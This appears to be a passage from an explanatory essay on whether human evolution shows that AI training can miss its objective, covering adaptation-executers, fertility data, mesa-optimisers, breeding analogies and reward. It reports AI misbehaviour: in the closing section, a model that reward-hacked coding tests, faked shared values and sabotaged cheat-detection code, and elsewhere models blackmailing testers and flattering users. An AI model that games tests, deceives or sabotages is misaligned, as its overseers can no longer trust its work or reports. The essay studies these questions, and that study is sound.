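Sotala and his critics would make different predictions if one side thought that selection would keep the same target after circumstances changed. Someone who believed that selection favoured darkness as such would expect dark moths to keep spreading after the air was clean again, as they would if a breeder preferred them. Both Sotala and his critics would expect pale moths to return. Someone who took the target to be the population's average fitness would wrongly expect the field of bushes in the earlier example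 never to become a forest.

The choice of fitness measure also affects predictions. In a shrinking population, a biologist who counts offspring per individual will expect the proportions of early and late breeders to stay the same, while one who uses growth per year will correctly expect the late breeders' share to increase.

The difference between "selection of" and "selection for" matters most when two traits stop occurring together. As long as every small ball is green, someone who thinks the toy sorts by colour will make the same correct predictions as someone who thinks it sorts by size. Their predictions will differ once someone drops in a small red ball.

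## What did selection build into human motivation?

For most of human history, sex regularly led to children, so an observer couldn't easily have told whether people wanted sex or children. Contraception separated the two, much as a small red ball separates size from colour in Sober's toy. Many people went on having sex but had fewer children. Researchers disagree on what this shows about the motives that selection gave us.

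### Adaptation-executers

In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), the anthropologist Donald Symons argues that nothing in the human mind aims at fitness in general. Selection instead produced many specific mechanisms, such as a taste for sugar, because each helped our ancestors leave more descendants. Biologists call a trait with this kind of history an *adaptation*, even if it is no longer useful.

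*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) gives an example from Israel's kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from infancy. As adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. The sociologist Joseph Shepher looked at nearly 3,000 marriages among people raised this way and found only 14 between members of the same childhood group.

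The proposed explanation is that people lose sexual interest in those they lived closely with in their first few years. Among our foraging ancestors, these were often siblings, and the children of siblings are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful allele. In the kibbutz, the same mechanism ruled out partners who were healthy, available and unrelated. There is no need to invent a reason why avoiding them might have raised someone's fitness, because the mechanism responds to living together in early childhood and would work the same way if the result were harmful.

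Tooby and Cosmides later summed up this view by calling organisms adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers. An *adaptation-executer* acts on evolved drives and habits without representing fitness as its aim. Its behaviour may still promote its fitness, but only where present conditions resemble past ones in the ways relevant to its drives. Tooby and Cosmides think people overlook this because selection superficially resembles goal-seeking. People attribute the goal of fitness to evolution and then to organisms too, which is the confusion Okasha warns against.

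### Human behavioural ecology

Human behavioural ecologists start from a different working assumption, that people adjust their behaviour to their circumstances in ways that raise their fitness. Symons quotes one of them, Robin Dunbar, who suggested in 1988 that all the different social systems within a species could follow from one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Dunbar thought that the same rule leads to different behaviour in different places, and he didn't think that genes dictate behaviour.

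John and Stamati Crook's study of Tibetan marriage is an example of this approach. Some Tibetan women marry several husbands, and the Crooks compared the number of children in these marriages with the number in others. They concluded that this kind of marriage raises fitness in certain conditions involving farming estates, landlords and taxes. Symons objects that none of these existed long enough to shape a mechanism for dealing with them. He also doubts that the opposite result would have led the Crooks to reject their assumption that people are disposed to learn adaptively.

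More generally, he considers counting children a poor way to find out what a trait is for. Even if fever fights infection, people with the highest fevers may have fewer children than people with none, because they are sicker. People who step out of the way of trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but nobody would study eyesight by counting those children.

These are good objections to using birth records to identify adaptations, but they matter less if the aim is only to predict behaviour. A behavioural ecologist who correctly predicts which Tibetans will share a wife has learned something, even without knowing what they think or feel, just as a biologist can predict how many eggs a bird will lay without knowing its genes.

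Behavioural ecologists and Symons both expect people's behaviour to vary with circumstances. As Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023) point out in *Is a Non-evolutionary Psychology Possible?*, an individual who did the same thing in every situation would be very unlikely to reproduce. But behavioural ecologists expect this flexibility to keep serving fitness in new conditions, whereas Symons thinks it serves a collection of older and narrower wants.

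### How a genome shapes what people want

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it contains at most about 750 megabytes of information. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells. The genome therefore can't specify each connection individually or directly encode an adult's values in them.

Selection can influence how a brain grows. Genes affect which proteins cells make and when, and this shapes the sense organs, what feels pleasant or painful, and how the brain learns. A child comes to like her grandmother's soup because her genes helped build a tongue that detects salt and a brain that seeks out what tasted good before, not because any gene contains a liking for that soup. Her liking also depends on her surroundings, since she would have grown fond of another soup if her family had cooked it instead.

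Fitness is difficult to build into such a system because nobody can sense it. People can taste sweetness within a second, but the effect of a marriage on a woman's number of grandchildren may take forty years to appear, and even then she can't compare it with the marriage she turned down. Symons similarly argues that selection couldn't have given men a preference for women of a certain age as such, only for visible features that reliably went with that age in the past.

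Symons compares a mind whose only rule was to maximise offspring to a chess program whose only rule was "win", which would have no way to tell a good move from a bad one. He also endorses the stronger claim that a general fitness-maximiser is impossible even in theory, but the comparison doesn't establish this. AlphaGo learned to play well largely from the results of its games. However, it played an enormous number of games, each with a definite result, while a person has only one life and gets no such result. So a brain could perhaps pursue fitness directly, but it would have great trouble learning how.

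Someone who reads about evolution might decide to spread his genes as widely as possible, so human brains can hold that aim. But it is hard for a genome to build the aim reliably into people who have never heard of genes. People can want food, sex, approval and the company of their children without knowing what a gene is, and those wants were usually enough for our ancestors to pass on their genes.

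Psychologists disagree about how specialised the evolved mechanisms are. Tooby and Cosmides think there are many, with different ones for choosing partners, detecting cheats and so on. Others explain most of the mind with a few general ways of learning. Nettle and Scott-Phillips caution that selection may not have divided up the mind in the same way as biologists divide up the problems of survival. People could be adaptation-executers on either account, because even a general learner needs something to count as a reward, and praise or a full stomach can do that without any reference to fitness.

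### Wealth, status and number of children

If people used their wealth and power to raise their fitness, the rich and powerful should have more children than others. In nonindustrial societies, they tend to. In 2016, Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined 288 results from 33 such societies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between men's status and their reproductive success. The link is consistent but weak, as status accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in men's reproductive success.

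Even in these societies, people do things that a fitness-maximiser would not. Among the Efe, foragers in the Ituri Forest of central Africa, men with more possessions are more likely to obtain wives. Yet about half the men smoke, and heavy smokers gave up many chances to earn food and goods. Symons quotes an anthropologist who knew Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk home, for a twelve-hour supply of tobacco and cannabis. Tobacco acts on brain mechanisms that evolved without it, so this behaviour can be explained without a hidden fitness benefit.

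In modern cities the link between wealth and children seems to reverse. Daniel Vining's *Social versus reproductive success* (1986) reviews evidence that people with more wealth, success or measured ability had fewer children. The exception was the generation whose children were born between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Researchers who believed that people exploit good conditions to spread their genes had mostly cited that generation. Vining called the negative link between success and fertility the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of human social behaviour in terms of evolution.

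Later research shows that richer people don't always have fewer children in modern societies. Many fertility surveys record only women's children, or the children in a household, so they miss much of the variation among men. Using Swedish population registers, which record both parents, the demographer Martin Kolk found that among men born between 1940 and 1970, those with higher lifetime incomes had more children. Among women, the link changed from negative to positive across the same birth years. Even so, prosperous Swedes aren't maximising their fitness, since most of them could afford to raise many more children than they have.

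A behavioural ecologist could answer that a few well-educated children might produce more grandchildren than many neglected ones. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012 by tracing the descendants of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929. The descendants of people with small families did better at school and earned more, but there were fewer of them.

Birth rates have fallen almost everywhere. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women worldwide were having about 2.3 children each, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the rate a population needs to replace itself. People would often like somewhat more children than they have. When Gallup asked Americans in 2023 how many children a family should ideally have, the answers averaged 2.7, still far fewer than most couples could manage. Symons observes that people know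 they could have more, because some families of ordinary means have very many children, yet hardly anyone copies them.

### Two readings of the evidence

One reading is that people never cared about fitness at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence, support it with the example of sperm banks. A man who fathers ten children through a sperm bank passes on as many copies of his genes as a man who raises ten at home, at a tiny fraction of the cost. If men wanted to maximise their fitness, they would pay a lot to donate, but instead the banks pay them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that most tyrants didn't try to use their power to have thousands of children.

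Sotala, by contrast, thinks selection made people want to have children and look after them, as well as want sex. Sex alone was never enough, because a baby dies without years of care. He therefore rejects the view that the desire for sex alone led people to have children until contraception broke the connection. He thinks people still want children, and cites a 2022 survey in which 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. The other 78 per cent presumably include some who were undecided, but most people evidently have children or hope to.

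He also argues that people weighed children against other things long before contraception. Among the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, parents killed about a fifth of their children. Anthropologists recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, of which 54 ended in infanticide. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp, and they tend to have smaller families than farmers, whose children can soon help with the work. On this reading, modern couples who stop at two children are weighing the same desires as their ancestors did, under conditions that again make children hard to raise.

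These figures are strong evidence against the simple story about sex and contraception. They are weaker evidence that nothing important has changed, because a small family may once have been the best way to leave descendants. Suppose a forager who gives birth every two years has eight children, but only two survive because she can't carry and feed them all. If she gave birth every four years, she would have four children, and three might survive. In a rich country today, nearly all eight would grow up. The reluctance to have another baby may be unchanged, but it now lowers fitness instead of raising it.

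This kind of mismatch can be used to explain too much. Nettle and Scott-Phillips criticise the popular theory that people become obese because they evolved an unlimited appetite for sugar when it was scarce. People do have mechanisms that regulate how much sugar they eat, and in Western countries obesity mainly affects the poor, although the rich can afford as much sugar as they want. Similarly, the theory that people evolved to want sex and now have the pill doesn't explain why farmers have more children than foragers, or why the link between income and children changed among Swedish women. Sotala at least attributes some of this variation to what children cost and contribute.

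The two readings are less opposed than they look. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that hardly anyone pursues fitness as such, and Sotala is right that most of the drives that once served it still motivate people. A mother can love her children without caring how common her alleles become. Her love is one of the mechanisms Symons describes, so both readings support his claim that people are adaptation-executers.

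### Replacing a child's DNA

Yudkowsky and Soares use a thought experiment to argue that people care little about their genes. Suppose a future treatment replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery, making them immune to every illness and lengthening their healthy life without changing their personality or causing side effects. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many parents would be delighted for their children to have it, and nearly everyone eventually would. If so, parents care about their children and not about propagating DNA.

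Critics have replied that selection doesn't propagate DNA either, if "DNA" means a particular molecule. Selection spreads a heritable trait, together with whatever carries it from parent to offspring. DNA takes few resources to make, so if selection favoured organisms simply for containing more of it, we would expect cells to be full of spare copies of the genome. They aren't, and human red blood cells even eject their nucleus, with all its DNA, as they mature. Selection favours copies only if they help to produce further generations.

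The reply is consistent with the mathematics of selection, since neither the replicator equation nor the Price equation is specific to DNA. Whether the thought experiment succeeds therefore depends on what the new machinery passes on, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not specify.

Suppose first that the machinery copies the information in the child's DNA, apart from some improvements to health, and that her own children inherit it. They will still have her nose and her temper, though the family now stores its traits in a different material. Parents who accept this treatment have given up DNA, but they may well have increased their fitness, since their healthy children could have more children.

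Suppose instead that the machinery is the same in everybody and builds all later children from one standard design. The parents' heritable traits then disappear after a generation, however many grandchildren they have. Parents who gladly accepted this version would show indifference to fitness in the sense that matters to selection. Fewer parents would probably accept it than the original version, but that is a guess, as is the prediction about the original case.

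A treatment for mitochondrial disease is a small real example. Mitochondria supply most of a cell's energy and have their own DNA, with 37 genes compared with about 20,000 in the nucleus. Mothers pass this DNA to their children, and faults in it can cause severe disease. In 2025 doctors in Newcastle, England, reported the births of eight babies after a treatment that gives the child a donor's healthy mitochondria and the parents' nuclear DNA. As Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, the parents exchanged some of the mother's DNA for their child's health. Using a donor's egg would have been a simpler way to avoid the disease, but the child would then have inherited none of the mother's nuclear genes. The parents' choice suggests that some people care about a biological connection, although they may value it for family resemblance or a feeling of kinship, without thinking about fitness.

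### Whether selection "trained" people to want offspring

The evidence about sperm banks and small families supports the claim that humans learned to want something other than maximising fitness. It doesn't support the claim, sometimes made by people who compare evolution to a teacher, that evolution trained humans to maximise fitness, since nothing scored our ancestors on their fitness and corrected them when they fell short. Symons likewise denies that modern people have gone "off track", because maximising fitness is neither part of the human design nor the wish of a designer.

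Sotala's reading allows a more modest claim, that selection favoured wanting children and people still want them. This is reasonable as long as "favoured" has Sober's causal sense, meaning that parents who cared for their babies had more surviving children because of that care. But selection favoured other wants too, and the balance between them shifts with circumstances, so nobody could have predicted from this claim alone whether people with antibiotics, pensions and contraception would want two children or ten.

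"Trained" is also a misleading word for what selection does, because training changes an individual, as when a toddler burns her hand and learns to avoid the stove. She learns from the pain, and selection helped give her the capacity to feel it, because feeling pain helped her ancestors survive. But selection never changed any of those ancestors. Those who wanted sex, grew fond of their babies and kept them alive left more descendants than those who didn't, so most of us inherited their wants.

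## What follows for comparisons between evolution and the training of AI?

AI developers adjust the systems they build, whereas natural selection never adjusted anybody's wants. Some researchers nevertheless treat human evolution as a warning about AI. They argue that evolution optimised people for passing on their genes, but people still invented contraception, so a company that trains an AI to be helpful may end up with one that wants something else.

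Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. To train a language model, developers first have it predict the next word in a large collection of text. After each batch of predictions, gradient descent adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. In a later stage, called *reinforcement learning*, developers score the model's answers or its attempts at tasks and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line or can tell everything it will do by inspecting the parameters.

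### The argument and its history

The argument from evolution has four steps.

1. Evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness.
2. Humans don't pursue genetic fitness, even now that many of them know what it is.
3. Training an AI on an objective resembles the way evolution produced humans.
4. Therefore, an AI trained on an objective may not pursue that objective.

"Genetic fitness" here usually means an individual's inclusive fitness.

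Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which calls a trained model a *mesa-optimiser* if it is itself an optimiser. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", so a mesa-optimiser is an optimiser one level down (*Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, 2022). The *inner alignment problem* is how to make a mesa-optimiser's objective match the one that developers used in training.

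Suppose a company trains a network to plan rectangular flower beds, always with 20 metres of fencing, and scores each plan by its area. The network might learn to maximise the area or to make the bed square. Either way, it would plan a bed of 5 metres by 5 and get the same score. Then a customer wants a bed against a wall, so only three sides need fencing. The largest possible bed is now 5 metres by 10, with an area of 50 square metres, but a network that had learned to make squares would enclose only about 44.

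Hubinger and colleagues warn that even if the training objective is safe, a mesa-optimiser (a trained model that is itself an optimiser) may pursue an objective that isn't. Earlier writers had called these models "optimization daemons", a term that came out of discussions of humans and evolution. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace it because they thought it made the systems sound too human.

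Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky used the comparison with evolution more forcefully in 2022. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities will suddenly improve across many fields and whatever had kept its behaviour acceptable will fail. He compares this to human evolution. Our ape ancestors couldn't reason about fitness, so they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became able to reason about fitness, they didn't start choosing meals and partners by calculating it, and they invented condoms. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky adds that even very hard training on an exact objective doesn't put a representation of that objective inside the system for it to pursue in new circumstances.

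Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) devotes its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", to the argument. They argue that nobody watching early evolution could have predicted that people would enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would have enormous tails. The book concludes that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, 2025). In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect that even an AI that cares about something like friendliness would invent things that are to friendliness what birth control is to fitness.

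### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The fourth step of the argument is only that an AI might not pursue its training objective. Soares, Yudkowsky and their readers often conclude something stronger, that we should expect AI systems to diverge drastically from that objective once they become much more capable.

One example is enough to establish that something can happen. If a bridge of a new design collapses, engineers know that such bridges can collapse, but they don't know whether one in two will or one in a thousand. Humans are likewise a single case, and evolution differs from AI training in many ways.

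The weak conclusion doesn't depend on evolution. A network has billions of parameters, and many different settings of them can produce the same good scores in training. So we can't infer from the scores how the network achieves them, or what it will do in situations unlike those in training. The flower beds and human evolution both illustrate this.

How far people have departed from what selection favoured matters to the strong conclusion. Kaj Sotala argued that most people still want the things their ancestors wanted. He accepts the weak conclusion but thinks human history counts against the strong one. A critic replied that old wants can produce drastically new behaviour. Some drives, such as breathing, are hardly more than a fixed behaviour, but others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, leave people to work out what to do. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease.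 Then, within a few generations, people gained the means to act on their old drives and wiped out smallpox, without acquiring any new drive.

Sotala replied that people thousands of years ago would have understood the eradication of smallpox. They would have cheered if told of sorcerers who destroyed a plague for ever. An AI that generalised in this way might do things we hadn't foreseen but would be glad of.

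Both points are sound, but they concern different dangers. The history of smallpox shows that we can't predict an agent's future actions from its past ones, even if its motives stay the same, but it doesn't show that the motives become alien. Sotala's reply helps only if the AI's motives are acceptable to begin with. If they merely resemble acceptable ones, as looking for squares resembles looking for large beds, the difference would show as the AI became more capable.

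### Whether the argument needs evolution to have an objective

Sotala mainly objects to the first step. Selection favoured different traits at different times, as with the peppered moths, whereas a developer who wants an AI to classify pictures can reward the same thing throughout. He therefore thinks training an AI to care about human values would be less like optimising people for fitness and more like selecting people to care for their children, which most parents still do.

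He is right that selection used no fixed objective, but a fixed objective doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue it. The flower-bed company always scored plans by area. In a real case from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse often went to the upper right corner anyway. The researchers had rewarded the mouse for reaching the cheese throughout training, but going to the corner had always earned the same reward.

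A fixed objective can also be the wrong one, as when Karl Sims's simulated creatures scored well for speed by falling over.

Defenders of the argument reply to Sotala that gradient descent has no goals either. On this view, the people who start a training run are like aliens who dropped the first self-copying molecule on the early Earth, because their hopes do not give the process a goal.

This reply confuses two meanings of having a goal. Gradient descent has no desires, but like the gardener's program it uses an objective function, because the computer calculates the error at each step to determine how to change the parameters. Natural selection has no objective in this sense, so the aliens would have had no line of code to edit.

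The defenders have a better reply, which reaches the weak conclusion without assuming that evolution optimised for anything. Selection favoured certain desires because of their effects at the time, and in modern conditions the same desires often have different effects. Training also favours certain patterns in a network because of their effects during training, so those patterns may have different effects later.

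The revised argument gives less support to the strong conclusion. In the original version, evolution pushed towards a single target for millions of years and missed it, which suggests that such a target is extremely hard to hit. But if nothing was aiming at fitness, we can't use the fact that people don't pursue it to estimate how often a deliberate attempt would fail.

### What kind of process training resembles

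Critics have proposed comparing AI training with processes other than natural selection. These processes differ mainly in who chooses what counts as success and in what they change.

| Process | What it changes | Who chooses what counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The shares of inherited types | Nobody |
| Selective breeding | The shares of inherited types | The breeder |
| Learning within a lifetime | Connections in one brain | Nobody for inborn rewards, parents and teachers for some others |
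| Training a neural network | Parameters in one network | The developer |

In AI training, someone chooses the criterion, and the process changes an individual. Of these two features, selective breeding shares only the first and learning only the second.

### Breeding for friendliness

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed breeding as a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, which he considers a relatively weak analogy, mainly because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks people bred to be friendly and *corrigible* (willing to accept correction) would quite likely be both across the range of situations people now face. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might fail only at a level far beyond present human abilities.

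Christiano calls the conclusion he draws from breeding tentative. In the same essay, he says there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately take control from humanity, and he accepts that training an AI to maximise a reward doesn't generally produce one that is motivated to maximise it. But he denies that human evolution justifies a confident forecast.

Dog breeders got much of what they selected for. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many breeds rarely attack people unprompted. It is less clear how a dog with superhuman intelligence would behave. It might look after its owner devotedly, or it might prefer to replace people with owners who played with it more.

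*The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, examines domestication in more detail while answering a different argument, Dan Hendrycks's 2023 claim that competition would subject AI systems to natural selection, which would favour selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich agree that such systems could meet Lewontin's three conditions, but they point out that dogs meet them too. People may kill dogs that bite or stop them from breeding, so selection has favoured meekness. We therefore can't predict from the conditions alone whether selfishness will spread, because that depends on who or what decides which individuals reproduce.

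Boudry and Friederich define animals as domesticated when humans control their reproduction. AI systems met this definition when the two wrote their paper, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with rivals. But they caution that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for being lethal. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, they would have "gone feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition between them could then be very dangerous.

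Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that understands how humans are selecting it and hides its selfishness to get through the selection. They reply that an AI would have to be selfish already to do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it doesn't settle the question of inner misalignment. If training happened to give a model an unwanted goal, the model might have a reason to hide it, even without generations of selfish ancestors. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave such cases aside.

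A more direct objection to the breeding comparison is that selection shapes only what the selector can detect. Deer and many other prey animals can't easily tell orange from green, so a tiger's orange coat does little to give it away when it hunts them in a green forest. Developers may likewise remove the faults they test for and leave others that their tests can't reveal. Selection can also have unwanted side effects, as when breeders who wanted flat-faced pugs got pugs that struggle to breathe. And dog breeders began with wolves, social animals with a familiar range of behaviour, while developers begin with random parameters.

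Those who think networks are more predictable than this reply that gradient descent doesn't pick at random among everything that passes the tests. There is evidence that it favours simple patterns. For example, a network that has to continue the series 2, 4, 6 is more likely to learn to add 2 than to learn an elaborate formula that also fits. If gradient descent does favour simple patterns, most of the bizarre possibilities are unlikely, however many there are.

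But the simplest pattern isn't necessarily the one developers want. Going to the upper right corner is about as simple as going to the cheese. Developers then have to find training examples that distinguish the two, which they can do only for differences they have thought of. Training has an advantage over breeding here, because a developer can supply billions of examples and repeat the whole process after finding a mistake.

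### Learning within one lifetime

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that comparing AI training to evolution is a mistake, because training a network is more like the learning inside one brain. Evolution changes genomes, and each genome builds a brain that starts learning almost from scratch. When the person dies, nearly everything the brain has learned is lost, except what others have picked up.

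Pope illustrates how lopsided this arrangement is by assuming that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. That comes to about 1.2 billion updates in each person's brain for every step of evolution. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning passed to the next generation through culture, culture would advance more than 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

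These figures are only a rough illustration, because an update in a brain and a generation of selection are different kinds of unit, and no one knows how much useful information either contributes. But Pope's explanation of the human leap in ability doesn't depend on the exact ratio. Brains had long been able to learn much faster than genomes could change, and once people could pass on what they learned, knowledge accumulated rapidly.

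Pope thinks AI developers would have to do something absurd to repeat the human case: build a learner whose own objective didn't include human values, give it billions of times more computing effort than the process supervising it, and then never intervene. He still thinks AI could improve very quickly by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research or gathering their own training data. But he expects developers to be able to study those routes by experiment, which makes the human case a poor guide to them.

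Pope also disputes the claim that people were "trained" in ancestral conditions and then "deployed" in modern ones. The brain of a woman who takes the pill today learned from modern surroundings from the start, so she and her distant ancestor are two separate training runs with similar starting points. Two networks that learn from different data would be expected to behave differently. Testing how well training carries over to new conditions would mean changing the surroundings of a single trained network, as Langosco and colleagues did with the mouse.

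This is a good objection to treating the whole difference between ancient and modern behaviour as a failure to generalise. It applies less well to individuals who first encounter something as adults. For example, when tobacco reached the Efe, men who had grown up without it could still come to want it.

Pope gives a similar answer about ice cream in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Selection couldn't have acted against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers who notice that a model has learned an unwanted preference can train it away. This difference is real, but it depends on developers noticing the problem in time.

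Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, argue that you do get what you train for. They emphasise how little of the brain evolution can control. The genome contains none of what a person learns in life, while gradient descent can adjust every parameter of a network. They compare evolution to a programmer who can adjust only the settings of a learning program, not the network it trains. It would be unsurprising if such a programmer had trouble predicting the result. By contrast, a child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree.

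The example is well chosen but one-sided. Children also learn to obey rules only while an adult is watching, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares fear AI will do. Developers do have an advantage over parents, because a child's inborn rewards are difficult to change. Bullying someone can feel good to a child even when the parents disapprove, whereas a developer can decide not to reward it. So the comparison with learning gives some reason to expect that training usually works, but it also provides familiar examples of learning that produces only the appearance of good values.

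### Whether trained systems aim at reward

If a brain's rewards are like an AI's training objective, we might expect adults to want reward above everything else. Some people do chase pleasure, but many would refuse a drug that made them permanently blissful and indifferent to their children. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that AI systems needn't aim at reward either, because reward in training reinforces the computations that led to it, and those needn't include a desire for reward.

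In one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning, called REINFORCE, the change in the parameters after an action is

change = learning rate × reward × the direction that makes that action more likely

Suppose a program goes left or right, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of going right at 1/(1 + e^−θ). θ starts at zero, so both directions are equally likely. If the program goes right, the last term in the formula is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 2, θ rises by 0.1, and the probability of going right rises to 52.5 per cent. A reward of 4 would have raised it to 55 per cent, and a reward of −2 would have lowered it to 47.5 per cent.

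The program's action determines which behaviour changes, and the reward determines whether that behaviour becomes more or less likely, and by how much. Nothing in the formula makes the program represent reward or want it. Reward therefore resembles fitness as Sotala describes it, a measure of how strongly the process favours something. It differs from fitness in that the computer has to read the reward before changing the parameters.

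Some evidence suggests that reward can matter less than people assume. In 2023 Anqi Li and colleagues studied programs that learned from recordings of earlier behaviour instead of by trial and error. On many standard tasks, the programs learned to perform well even when the researchers set every reward to zero or reversed the rewards. The recordings contained enough sensible behaviour to learn from. The researchers noted that programs learning by trial and error are much more sensitive to wrong rewards.

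Turner's claim also has limits, because a trained system can aim at reward even though it needn't. A program can predict how much reward each possible plan would bring and choose the plan with the most. Such a program aims at reward, since it uses predicted reward in the same way that the gardener's program uses area. A language model that has read about its own training might also work out what its developers will reward and act accordingly.

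People draw opposite lessons from Turner's claim. It supports the weak conclusion because it gives a mechanical reason why a system may not pursue its training objective. But it also suggests that reward was never the right standard for judging the result. On this view, the mouse that ran to the corner was doing what it had practised, and we should predict a system's behaviour from the actions that training strengthened.

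That advice is hard to follow in the cases that matter. The mouse had practised going to the cheese as often as going to the corner. Even someone who knew its entire training history couldn't have predicted which it would go to once the cheese was no longer in the corner, unless they also knew which of the two patterns that kind of network learns more easily.

### Human numbers as a measure of success

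Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, draws the opposite conclusion. Humans outnumber a typical species of great ape by more than 10,000 to one, so if evolution's objective is to make copies of genes, humans are one of its greatest successes. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually made species lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations that had died out, but we don't.

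The main objection is that selection favours alleles that increase their share of the gene pool, whether or not they become more numerous. A reader of Cannell's essay illustrated this with two imaginary genes, to which we have added numbers. Gene A gives its bearers 5 per cent more offspring than others have, but reduces everyone's offspring by 0.2 per cent for every 1 per cent of the population that carries it. It spreads to everyone, and each individual then has 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 times as many offspring as before. Gene B gives its bearers 5 per cent fewer offspring than others have, but increases everyone's offspring by 0.2 per cent for every 1 per cent of the population that carries it. It disappears, even though individuals would have 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 times as many offspring if they all carried it.

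If total numbers were the objective, gene B should have won. Cannell replies that selection also acts between groups and species, so a gene that ruins its species eventually disappears along with it. That can happen, but usually too slowly to save gene B, because gene A spreads within a population far faster than species replace one another.

Cannell also argues that the exact measure matters little, since humans aren't close to failure by any reasonable standard. That fairly answers the claim that human intelligence has been a disaster for human genes. It is less relevant to what people want, because farming and medicine multiplied nearly everyone's alleles together without anyone having to pursue fitness. Evolution is also almost certain to look successful if we choose its objective by finding a species that has done well and picking something it has a lot of.

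The comparison would be more reassuring if AI systems were like the human population, with many individuals of differing motives. In a later dialogue, Cannell accepted that the comparison fails if a single AI suddenly takes over the world. He likened this to a medieval person gaining magical control of everything. He gave a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting world would still do well by the standard of human genes, and acknowledged that this leaves a high risk of catastrophe.

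### Evidence from trained models

Some critics think all these comparisons are no longer useful. In 2005 nobody could study a capable language model, so a loose comparison with evolution may have been among the best guides available. Researchers can now train models and observe what they do, which these critics consider much better evidence, even if it is incomplete.

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no evidence of this kind. The book's online appendix does list six kinds of troubling behaviour by AI models, including blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users excessively. Yudkowsky and Soares take these as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that these three behaviours are all very human. They also wrote in November 2025 that people used AI systems in millions of unfamiliar situations every day and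 rarely if ever caught one plotting to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider a model's good behaviour strong evidence of its motives, because developers trained it until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office. That suspicion would be silly without further evidence, but we trust the coworker partly because no one has spent months rewarding her for seeming generous. However, if neither good nor bad behaviour can count against a theory about a model's motives, observing models can't support the theory either.

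Researchers can learn more from experiments than from casual observation, because they can change the training and compare the results. One of the most worrying experiments came from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in November 2025. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early so that it counted as a pass. They then trained it on real coding tasks where these tricks worked, and it learned to cheat, as expected.

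The model also began to do things nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with imaginary criminals, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' values. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved on some longer tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this kind of result, since the developers couldn't have predicted the new behaviour from the scoring rule.

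The researchers also found that when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but its other kinds of misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. One explanation is that in human writing, people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, so a model that learns to cheat against instructions also picks up those other traits. This fits Barnett and colleagues' view that models' faults are human ones. It also means that the same reward for the same actions can produce quite different models, depending on what the surrounding text implies about those actions.

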